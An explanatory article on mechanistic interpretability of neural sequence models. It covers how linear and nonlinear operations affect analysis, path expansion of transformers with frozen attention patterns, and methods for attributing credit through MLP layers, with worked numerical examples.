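# Separating linear from nonlinear computation to interpret neural sequence models

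## Linear and nonlinear operations, and what a nonlinearity costs an analyst

A neural sequence model is a program that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a text or the samples of a recording, and computes an output at each position, often a prediction of the next item. Large language models are the best-known kind. Engineers choose the model's operations, and training sets the numbers inside them, called weights. Nobody writes down the method the trained model uses to make its predictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on a given input.

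Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that most of the arithmetic in these models is linear, with nonlinear steps in between. Ordinary matrix algebra can be used to analyze the linear part but not the nonlinear steps, so much interpretability research consists of methods for separating the two.

A map $f$ is linear if its output for a sum of inputs is the sum of its outputs for each input, so that $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$. Matrix multiplication is linear. A linear map plus a constant is affine. The function $f(x) = 3x + 2$ is affine but not linear, because $f(1) + f(1)$ counts the constant twice and equals 10, while $f(2)$ is 8. A product $xy$ is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each factor when the other is held constant, but doubling both factors quadruples the product. "Nonlinearity" covers every operation that is neither linear nor affine, including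 products of two signals.

### The operations of a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector of a few hundred to many thousand numbers, and that vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer then computes an update and adds it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ computes

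$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention update. The equation leaves out a normalization step that precedes each block in modern models. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Only the division is nonlinear. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that the whole step becomes affine once one treats the standard deviation as a constant. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square.

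Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head multiplies the stream at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another gives a score, and a softmax (exponentiate the scores, then divide by their total) turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds it to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) divides this computation into a QK circuit, which produces the pattern, and an OV circuit, which determines what the head moves given the pattern. The OV circuit is a single matrix, $W_O W_V$, where $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the values, so nearly all of the head's nonlinearity is in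 the QK circuit.

An MLP layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ separately at each position. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and GeLU is a similar but smooth function. Each entry of the activation function's output is a neuron. Many current models depart from this form. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, which passes one projection of the stream through an activation function and multiplies the result by a second projection. DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture-of-experts layers, in which a further nonlinear step selects the MLPs that run on each token.

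At the end, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, and a final softmax converts the logits to probabilities.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries one vector, the hidden state, along the sequence and updates it at every step. The plain version computes $h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$ from the old state and the new input. Removing $\sigma$ and the constant $b$ leaves a linear recurrence, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, which is the core of the state-space models that have revived recurrent networks. Gated networks such as the LSTM and the GRU instead add nonlinearity. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the state and the input, that multiplies another signal. In an update such as $h_t = g_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-g_t) \odot c_t$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, a gate near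 1 preserves the old state and a gate near 0 overwrites it with the candidate $c_t$. Brenner and Koppe (2025) observe in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* that gates made long memories trainable but also made the internal dynamics more complex.

| Operation | Kind |
|---|---|
| Embedding and unembedding | linear |
| Addition to the residual stream | linear |
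| Query, key, value and output maps | linear, or affine in models with bias terms |
| Attention score (query times key) | bilinear |
| Softmax | nonlinear |
| Averaging values with the attention pattern | bilinear in pattern and values; linear once the pattern is given |
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | nonlinear, through the division only |
| Matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ of an MLP layer, with biases | affine |
| ReLU | nonlinear, piecewise linear |
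| GeLU, sigmoid, tanh | nonlinear |
| Multiplying a signal by a gate | bilinear, with a nonlinear function inside the gate |
| Linear recurrence | linear |

### What linear maps make easy, and why they do not suffice

The final stream is a sum of everything the layers added and the original embedding, and the unembedding is linear. Leaving the final normalization aside, the logit of a token is therefore also a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. This lets an analyst calculate how much a given head contributed directly to the logit of "Paris".

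Consecutive linear maps also multiply into a single linear map. Suppose an early layer adds the vector $(2, 1)$ to the stream whenever it detects some property, and a neuron in a much later layer reads from the stream with weights $(0.5, -1)$. The direct connection between them is $0.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 0$, so the earlier signal doesn't affect the later neuron unless an intermediate layer picks it up and passes it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call such products virtual weights. An analyst can compute them without running the model, and they hold for every input, which testing on examples could not establish.

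A model made only of affine layers would be of little use, because any number of them in a row is equivalent to one. For two layers, $W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = W_2 W_1 x + (W_2 b_1 + b_2)$, which is again affine. A single affine layer cannot capture how "not" reverses the meaning of the word after it. If a model scores a phrase by adding up a score for each word, "not" shifts the scores of "good" and "bad" by the same amount, so if "good" scores above "bad", "not good" also scores above "not bad".

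Extra depth gives a linear recurrent network more memory. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) proves that each added layer enlarges the set of functions the network can compute, because it adds hidden units that can hold information for longer. But when the total number of units is fixed, one wide layer is strictly more expressive than a deep stack. Context-dependent switching needs a nonlinearity because, as Brenner and Koppe explain, the state of a linear recurrence can decay, oscillate or grow, but a new input has the same effect on it whatever the state is.

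A network does not need nonlinearities everywhere, though. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) found that removing the activation function from the recurrence raised test accuracy on most tasks in a long-sequence benchmark. Those networks kept nonlinear blocks between their recurrent layers, and the paper argues on theoretical grounds that this is enough to approximate highly nonlinear systems. Designers therefore have some freedom in where they put nonlinearities, and their choice matters to an analyst.

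### Four costs of a nonlinearity

Take a neuron that computes ReLU$(x - 1)$, where $x$ is the sum of what two earlier components send it. One sends 0.8 and the other 0.7. Either alone falls short of the threshold and the neuron outputs 0. Together they give 1.5, and the output is 0.5. How much of the 0.5 is due to each? Several standard rules for assigning credit give these answers:

| Rule | Credit to the 0.8 | Credit to the 0.7 | Total |
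|---|---|---|---|
| Output with this source alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in output when this source is removed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gradient × input (local slope times value) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients (slope averaged on the way up from zero) | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value (average over both orders of adding the sources) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For a linear neuron, all five rows would agree. Here the contributions no longer add, which is the most basic difficulty a nonlinearity creates, and three of the rules miss the true total. The last two rules both give the right total but divide it differently, so requiring the right total doesn't determine the split. The split also depends on the starting point. DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), explains an output by its difference from the output on a reference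 input. With zero as the reference, its basic rule gives the same split as integrated gradients. If the reference is an ordinary input on which the first source sends 0.6 and the second sends nothing, the credit becomes 0.11 and 0.39. None of these figures is wrong, because each answers a different question, and the neuron itself gives no reason to prefer one.

Trained models contain cases like this. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts connections in a language model into AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, whose inputs contribute additively. In its test task, the model must complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The attention heads that copy out the right name need support from two other kinds of head at once, which makes this an AND gate much like the neuron above. Adding sources one at a time would miss both inputs to an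 AND gate. Removing them one at a time fails for an OR gate, because the remaining source is enough to activate it.

A nonlinearity also makes an explanation depend on the input. On the inputs 0.8 and 0.7, the neuron behaves as $x - 1$, and raising either source by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. On 0.4 and 0.3, it behaves as the constant 0, and small changes to either source have no effect. Attention has the same effect on a larger scale. If we record the attention pattern on one sentence and hold it fixed, as path expansion requires, the rest of an attention-only model is linear, but the next sentence has a different pattern and therefore a different linear map.

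A local description can be exact and still misleading. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. When such a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, the softmax is saturated, so small changes to the scores barely change its output. The gradient is then close to zero even for the token that made the position a match.

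Nonlinearities can also create a large number of cases to analyze. A ReLU is either on or off, so $P$ of them have up to $2^P$ on-off combinations, each with its own affine map. Thirty units can have more than a billion. Brenner and Koppe keep the number manageable by building recurrent networks in which only a few units have a ReLU, and by recording which combinations occur while the network runs. Products create many terms instead. An attention score in the second layer of a transformer is a product of two sums. If the first layer has twelve heads, each sum has thirteen terms (the embedding and the twelve head outputs), and multiplying them out gives 169. Bilinear operations are easier to analyze in this respect than other nonlinearities, because each term is exact and the list of terms is the same for every input. Some researchers design MLP layers around that property.

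Finally, a nonlinearity limits what an analyst can count as a part of the network. In a purely linear network, the individual entries of an intermediate vector are not special, because one can rotate the vector, build the opposite rotation into the next matrix, and get the same outputs. This no longer works in general when an activation function acts on each entry separately. For example, ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. But if we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, it becomes $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. Because the choice of axes now affects the result, the neurons are real units of the computation, and researchers call their axes a privileged basis.

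Many neurons in language models are hard to interpret because they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated. Interpretability researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The nonlinearity may be part of the reason. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. The linear network stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, a network with a ReLU on its output stored more than five by letting them share dimensions.

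The simplest way for two features to share an axis is to point in opposite directions, so that the stored value is $x_1 - x_2$. When only the first is active, at 0.9, a linear readout gives 0.9 for it and a spurious $-0.9$ for the other. ReLU sets the spurious value to zero. The scheme fails only when both features are active, which seldom happens if they are rare. It is less certain whether this mechanism causes polysemantic neurons in large models. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis for these neurons, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

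### Linear does not mean understood

Even without these four difficulties, an analyst could still struggle to understand a model. Elhage and colleagues reduced a one-layer attention-only transformer to tables that show how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. They compare the result to a giant linear regression, which holds no algorithmic mystery but is too large for anyone to keep in their head. Single entries can also mislead, since a head may have a weight of zero for some token only because another head already handles that token. Summary statistics reveal some of the structure. From the signs of the matrices' eigenvalues, Elhage and colleagues estimated that 10 of the model's 12 heads mostly copy tokens, though they warn that positive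 eigenvalues don't prove copying.

Size and nonlinearity are separate obstacles, and a model can have either one without the other. *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters* describes a ReLU network with 10 parameters that picks out the second-largest number in a sequence of two, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The network is nonlinear but small enough to draw, because its output is piecewise linear in two inputs, with pieces bounded by rays from the origin.

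### Linear computation and linear representation

Discussions of linearity in neural networks often treat two questions as one. The first is whether an operation is linear, which a reader can determine from the architecture's equations. The second is whether the model stores a concept as a direction in its activations, so that a larger amount of the concept means a longer step along that direction. The claim that it does is called the linear representation hypothesis, and only experiments on trained models can test it.

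A model can compute a feature nonlinearly and still store it linearly. The output of the neuron from the previous example indicates that both sources were active, which no linear map could compute. If the model then multiplies that output by a fixed vector and adds the result to the stream, it has stored the feature linearly. *Toy Models of Superposition* makes the same point more generally, saying that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input and that only the step from features to activations is linear.

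Evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, by Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a strong version, in which models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. Many features support the hypothesis, including sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, by Csordás, Potts and colleagues, provides evidence against the strong version. They trained gated recurrent networks to repeat a sequence. The networks stored the token at each position at its own order of magnitude, in layers like those of an onion, and the researchers could not find a separate direction for each position's token.

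The survey also counts as a counterexample the circle on which some language models represent the days of the week. Whether it is one depends on the definition of a linear representation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that a representation is linear if its features combine by addition and grow by scaling, and that a feature spread over two dimensions can satisfy both conditions. A circle can also make a computation linear, because moving every day on to the next is a rotation by a seventh of a turn, which can be done by multiplying by a matrix.

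A linear readout may fail to recover a feature that a model stores linearly, because features that share dimensions interfere with one another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear readout separately, and proves a gap between what linear and nonlinear readouts can recover. Even with a linear readout, the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons.

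A model's architecture may nonetheless affect how it represents features. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that because the OV circuits and the unembedding are linear, any feature that passes through them must occupy the same subspace in every context. Their theorem assumes that a linear map can recover the feature, which is much of what needs explaining, so their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with an MLP in place of the linear unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the same activations) reached about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged its numbers on a circle anyway and the probe succeeded, so a nonlinear readout allows a linear representation but does not require one.

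Whether a linear probe finds a concept can also depend on how the analyst describes the concept. Lee and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were only 62 to 75% accurate. Probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% in the fourth layer. An Othello move flips the discs it traps, and which discs it traps depends on the whole position, so no linear map from the list of moves yields the board. The probe's success shows where the model stores the board state, but not how the earlier layers computed it.

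## Writing a transformer as a sum of paths with attention patterns frozen

Once an attention head's pattern is fixed, the rest of its computation is linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore recorded the patterns on one input, treated them as constants, and multiplied out everything else, which gives a sum with one term for each path from an input token to an output logit. They did this for transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and left out biases and normalization to simplify the algebra. Later researchers have tried to extend the idea to complete models, where the MLP layers are the main obstacle.

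### Freezing the patterns

Picture the residual stream $x$ as a table with one vector for each position. A head's matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ change each vector without regard to its position, while averaging with its pattern $A$ mixes positions and treats all entries of a vector alike. The order of the operations therefore makes no difference, and the head reduces to

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x.$$

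Here the tensor product $\otimes$ means that $A$ acts across positions and $W_O W_V$ acts within each one. For position $i$, the formula is $h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$.

This is not yet linear, because $A$ depends on $x$. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model. The analyst records every head's attention pattern in the first run and overwrites each head's pattern with the recorded one in the second, so the softmaxes inside the heads no longer have any effect. The logits stay the same on the original input, but the second run computes a linear function of the tokens, if we represent each token as a vector with a 1 in that token's entry and 0 everywhere else.

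### Expanding one layer

The simplest case has no layers at all. The model embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it, so the logits are $W_U W_E$ times the token. Such a model can only learn which tokens tend to follow which. Adding one layer of heads, and writing $W_{OV}^h$ for the product $W_O W_V$ of head $h$, gives

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E).$$

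The first term is the direct path, which bypasses the heads. It still depends only on the current token. Elhage and colleagues found that it often handles pairs that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each of the other terms describes the effect on the logits of the tokens a head attends to.

A head term involves three tokens: the earlier token the head attends to, the current token, and the token whose logit changes. The attention pattern depends on the first two, and the OV circuit links the first to the third. Nothing in a single head depends on all three at once, and this causes errors. Suppose a head attends to "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must then also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the expanded weights of their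 one-layer models. An analyst can find and explain these errors without running the model on any text.

### Expanding two layers

Heads in a second layer read a stream that already contains the first layer's outputs. Multiplying out the two layers gives three groups of terms:

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h} A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E) + \sum_{h_1,\,h_2} (A^{h_2}A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E).$$

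The middle sum runs over the heads of both layers, and the last over every pairing of a first-layer head with a second-layer head. With 12 heads in each layer, the expansion has 1 direct term, 24 single-head terms and 144 two-head terms. Elhage and colleagues call the two-head terms virtual attention heads, because each behaves like a head with its own pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its own OV circuit. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

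A model whose residual stream holds one number per position is small enough to work through by hand. This one has two layers with one head each, and its input is two tokens with embeddings 4 and 2. We want the output at the second position, where both heads attend equally to the two positions. The first position can attend only to itself. The first head's OV circuit multiplies by 1, the second head's multiplies by 2, and the unembedding leaves the result unchanged.

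| Path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 2 |
| First head only | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 | 3 |
| Second head only | 2 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2) | 6 |
| First head, then second | 2 × (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2) | 7 |
| Total | | 18 |

The weight of 0.75 in the last path is the virtual head's attention to the first token. Half of the second head's attention goes to the first position, which holds only the first token, and another quarter reaches that token through the mixture at the second position. Running the model normally gives the same total. The first head adds 4 and 3 to the two positions, making the streams 8 and 5. The second head then adds 2 × 6.5 = 13 to the 5, which gives 18.

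With the patterns frozen, the output is 3 times the first embedding plus 3 times the second, so changing the first embedding from 4 to 8 should raise the output from 18 to 30. But in a real model, the new token would also change the attention scores. If the second head's weight on the first position rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the output would be 37.2. The expansion is exact for the input on which the analyst recorded the patterns, but its accuracy on another input depends on how similar the patterns are there.

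### Direct logit attribution

Often an analyst only wants to know which components raised or lowered a particular token's logit. Because the final stream is a sum, direct logit attribution can measure each component's contribution as the dot product $w_t \cdot c$, where $w_t$ is the token's unembedding vector and $c$ is the vector the component added at the last position. These contributions add up to the logit, apart from constants, if the scale of the final normalization is held fixed.

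In the example, direct logit attribution credits the first head with 3 and the second with 13. The path table splits that 13 into 6 from the second head alone and 7 from information that passed through the first head and then the second. Direct logit attribution credits only the last component on each path, so a component that works entirely through later ones gets no credit.

The choice of score also matters. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a head that raises all logits by 3 does not change the prediction. Analysts therefore usually attribute the difference between two tokens' logits, or the centered logit, which is the amount by which one logit exceeds the average. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) show that attributing the raw logit can be badly misleading. In GPT-2 small, raw logits are often around −100. They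 tested AttnLRP, a method that passes credit backward through a network by a rule for each layer. The method passed on a sentence if removing the tokens it ranked highest hurt the prediction more than removing those it ranked lowest. It passed on 99% of sentences when applied to the centered logit and on 6% when applied to the raw one.

A single component's top token can also seem unrelated to the model's prediction. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer that can finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". They split the logits into the contributions of the direct path, the attention heads and the MLP layer. The direct path's highest score went to " Mrs", the attention path's to "ely" and the MLP's to "ATION". A list of these top tokens would not explain the prediction, because "E"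 had the highest total only after adding the fairly high scores it received from all three.

### Measuring how much the longer paths matter

A virtual head never exists as a separate activation while the model runs, so nobody can delete it by setting something to zero. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove all paths above a given length at once:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
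2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the logits.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. This lets in the paths through one head.
4. Repeat. Every further run lets in paths through one more head.

In the example above, the output is 2 after step 2, 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 after step 3, and 18 after one more run. On real text, the analyst records the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, after every run. The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal value of paths of the length added by the later run.

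In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the two-head paths, or virtual heads, reduced the loss only slightly. Most of the improvement over the direct path came from single heads, especially those in the second layer. The researchers concluded that an analyst could mostly ignore virtual heads in this model, but expected them to matter more in larger models.

The first layer was still important. The algorithm uses attention patterns saved from the intact model, so removing the two-head paths preserves the first layer's influence on the second layer's patterns. That influence was essential in this model, because its induction heads use the output of a first-layer head that attends to the previous token to determine where they attend. The experiment measures only what Elhage and colleagues call V-composition, in which one head supplies the content another head moves. They also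 describe Q- and K-composition, in which an earlier head changes a later head's queries or keys, and they suggest that variants of the algorithm could isolate these.

They later found a bug in the code that produced a diagram of how strongly the heads in the two layers were connected, and corrected the diagram. The new version shows more composition than the original, and it shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug did not affect the loss measurements.

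### What the MLP layers leave over

MLP layers contain about two-thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer. Their activation function is nonlinear, so it separates each path through the layer into two linear parts. Path expansion still works before the activation function. In a one-layer model, the input to a neuron is a sum of a direct term and one term for each head, just like a logit. The computation after the activation function is also linear, and for the last MLP layer a single matrix, the unembedding times the layer's output weights, gives the effect of each neuron on every logit.

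Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, applied the same accounting to BERT, an older transformer that processes a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. They wrote the final vector at each position as

$$e_t = i_t + h_t + f_t + c_t,$$

where $i_t$ comes from the input embedding, $h_t$ from all the attention heads, $f_t$ from all the MLP layers (which they call feed-forward layers) and $c_t$ from the biases. On real text, the sum matched BERT's own vectors to within one part in ten million. Given the attention weights and the normalization scales, every term except $f_t$ is a linear combination of vectors, and they describe $f_t$ as the single bottleneck that prevents a complete linear decomposition. A fitted linear map imitates it only in part.

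The MLP term is also large. Mickus and colleagues measured each term's importance by its dot product with the whole vector, divided by that vector's squared length, so that the four shares add up to 1. The input's share starts high and falls to 0.045 in the last layer. The attention heads' share never averages above 0.3, while the MLP layers' share is 0.4 or more in most layers. The biases account for up to 23% of the output. These shares call for some caution because normalization in BERT rescales the stream after every block, and the MLP outputs pass through fewer of these steps than the attention outputs, which probably affects their size. Mickus and colleagues also warn that the terms are not independent, since the heads' early contributions change what the MLP layers compute later.

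### Exact sums that include the MLP layers

Freezing works for attention because the frozen pattern multiplies a signal that is still linear in its sources. If an analyst freezes a neuron's activation, however, the neuron's output becomes a constant that cannot be attributed to any source. Any method that traces contributions through an MLP layer therefore needs an extra rule for dividing each neuron's output among its sources.

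*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) replaces the activation function with its tangent line at the neuron's actual input, $\sigma(z) \approx sz + b$, which is exact at that point. Each token's contribution to that input is multiplied by the slope $s$, and the intercept $b$ goes into a separate vector that collects all constants. With the slopes, attention patterns and normalization scales frozen, the logits are exactly the sum of one vector for each input token and the vector of constants.

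*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) freezes each neuron's activation and divides it among pieces of the residual stream. It passes the pieces through the model in parallel and gives each piece $m$ a share of a neuron's output equal to $e^{a_m}/\sum_k e^{a_k}$, where $a_m$ is the piece's contribution to the neuron's input. The pieces can represent tokens, heads or chosen directions in the stream, and they always add up to the original activations.

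A third approach runs each source through the MLP layer separately. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the layer's output as $\text{mlp}(a + x) = \text{mlp}(a) + \text{mlp}(x) + \text{Cps}$, where $a$ is the attention output, $x$ is the layer's input, and Cps is a "compensation" term equal to the difference between the actual output and the sum of the two separate outputs. Separating the individual heads as well gives 29 components for each layer of GPT-2 small, two of which are compensation terms.

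Chen, Plaat and van Stein divide a neuron's credit among its sources in proportion to their contributions to its input. The previous section's neuron, ReLU$(x-1)$ with inputs of 0.8 and 0.7 and an output of 0.5, shows how far these rules differ.

| Rule | Credit to the 0.8 | Credit to the 0.7 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent line (Oh and Schuler) | 0.80 | 0.70 | −1.00, constant |
| Exponential shares (Hong and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0 |
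| Proportional shares (Chen, Plaat and van Stein) | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Each source alone (Chen, Yang and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0.50, compensation |

Every row adds up to 0.5, so all four rules are exact in that they lose nothing, but this is a weak requirement. The compensation formula would hold for any function, because Cps is defined as the difference between the two sides, and here it contains the entire output. Exponential shares would assign 0.10 even to a third source that contributed nothing to the neuron's input, because $e^0$ is 1. Evidence for which rule is best has to come from experiments, since all four give the same sum.

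Oh and Schuler used their decomposition to study which words a language model relies on. They subtracted one token's vector from the logits, recomputed the probabilities and recorded how much less likely the actual next word became. On two English corpora, with the 125-million-parameter OPT model, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradients. Regressions suggested that the model relies mainly on words that often occur together, and less on grammatical links or repeated mentions of the same person or thing. The attention patterns, scales and slopes still come from a run that included the word, so subtracting its vector is not the same as deleting it.

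Hong and colleagues ran a harder test by changing the input and rerunning the model. They gave chat models a question along with a false statement, used DePass to find the tokens that contributed most to a direction associated with untruthfulness, and masked those tokens. On one set of factual prompts, Llama-2-7b was right 58% of the time without the false statement and 10% with it. Masking raised accuracy to 43%, compared with 26% for TACS, an earlier method that checks each token's own activations for untruthfulness. With Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was 72% without the statement, 10% with it, 56% after DePass masking and 33% after TACS masking. DePass did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and TACS did better with both Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions. The decomposition finds tokens that matter, at least for this purpose, but the experiment doesn't show that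 it divides credit correctly inside the MLP layers.

The evidence for the compensation approach comes instead from experiments that remove paths. Chen, Yang and colleagues looked for paths in GPT-2 small that support particular skills, such as repeating a sequence from earlier in the text. Removing the few hundred paths they linked to a skill changed the predicted token for almost every example, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. Their paths run through the heads and MLP terms but not the compensation terms, so the search leaves out the part of the computation where sources interact.

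### UNPACK

UNPACK, a method by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, is the most detailed attempt to trace paths through a complete model. It treats both heads and MLP layers as weighted sums of vectors. A head weights the values at different positions by its attention pattern, and an MLP layer weights the output vectors of its neurons by their activations. UNPACK records all these weights in one run of the model, then works backward from the output.

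UNPACK begins with direct logit attribution, which gives every component some credit. It then divides a component's credit among the positions or neurons that supplied its output, and passes each share back to the earlier components that contributed to it. At an attention head, it splits the credit equally among the query, key and value. It repeats this process until all the credit has reached the input tokens. Because it follows queries and keys, UNPACK can trace routes that path expansion with frozen patterns leaves out, though the equal split is a convention that nothing in the model implies.

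Chen, Plaat and van Stein first tested the strength of individual connections in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They estimated each component's effect on later attention heads from how much it varies the attention scores across positions, and its effect on later MLP layers from the size of its contribution to the neurons' inputs. They then removed 56 to 156 components per model, subtracting each one's output from the input of all later attention layers or all later MLP layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted held-out text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between predicted strength and actual damage was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP layers. Some of this correlation may reflect size alone, since components that write longer vectors tend to score higher and to do more damage when removed.

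The strengths do not depend on the backward pass, so the Pythia correlations provide little evidence about the traced routes. To test the routes, Chen, Plaat and van Stein used GPT-2 small and the task of naming the person who receives something. If a text introduces Alice and Bob and then has Bob hand over a drink, the model should continue with "Alice". Earlier work had mapped a circuit of 26 heads for this task by path patching, which replaces the signal on one connection with its value from an altered prompt and measures the effect. UNPACK recovered three known connections in that circuit, including whether they ran through queries, keys or values. In each case, a head of the expected type appeared in at least 95% of traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. For instance, heads that suppress the repeated name ranked first among the query inputs of the heads that copy out the answer,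 but only tenth among their key inputs.

These rankings leave out the heads in the first layer, which received a lot of credit on every prompt. With them included, one of the expected connections dropped from third place to seventh. Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared the results with those from similar prompts in which no name is repeated. On those prompts, components from the known circuit appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the layers where most of them are, while the first-layer heads appeared just as often. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first-layer heads act like a constant that the model needs whatever the task. A large contribution therefore does not prove that a component matters for the task at hand. Checking whether it does requires a well-matched second prompt, which does not exist for every task.

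UNPACK ranked input tokens by importance about as well as the best existing method. The researchers erased tokens from 300 sentences, starting with either the most or the least important, and measured the average gap in the model's confidence between the two orders. The gap was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for an earlier method called Information Flow Routes, and close to zero for a random order.

This performance depends on letting the shares be inexact. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum produces enormous shares. Contributions of 10 and −9, for example, add up to 1 and would get shares of 1,000% and −900%. UNPACK puts a lower limit on the divisor, so the shares no longer add up to exactly 100%. Without the limit, its ranking was no better than chance in a test on only 15 prompts.

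### Too many paths and too many weights

In an attention-only model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, path expansion gives $(H+1)^L$ terms. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the dimensions of GPT-2 small, has about 23 trillion terms, of which 9,504 pass through exactly two heads. Once everything is linear, one can compute useful totals without listing every term by passing all the contributions of one token through the model together, as DePass does. UNPACK lists individual routes but drops any whose credit falls below a threshold, so it can miss an effect spread over many routes that each have little credit.

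Even when there are few paths, their matrices are very large. Each head's full table has 2.5 billion entries, so the 144 virtual heads of a two-layer model would need 360 billion. The tables are easy to store, because a head passes everything through a small space, often of 64 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping them as products of thin matrices, which takes about 6.4 million numbers per head, and computing eigenvalues from a 64-by-64 matrix instead of one with 50,000 rows. Reading a full table would still mean going through billions of entries.

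Large entries are not always worth interpreting, either. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a model with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization, then replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder (a wider layer in which few units are active at once) plus a term for the transcoder's errors. Multiplying out all the connections gave about 331 million virtual weights. The largest weight on the direct path from "IN" raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues call such weights interference weights and attribute them to compressing many connections into a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. Removing one would barely reduce the training loss if other paths reliably outweigh its effect.

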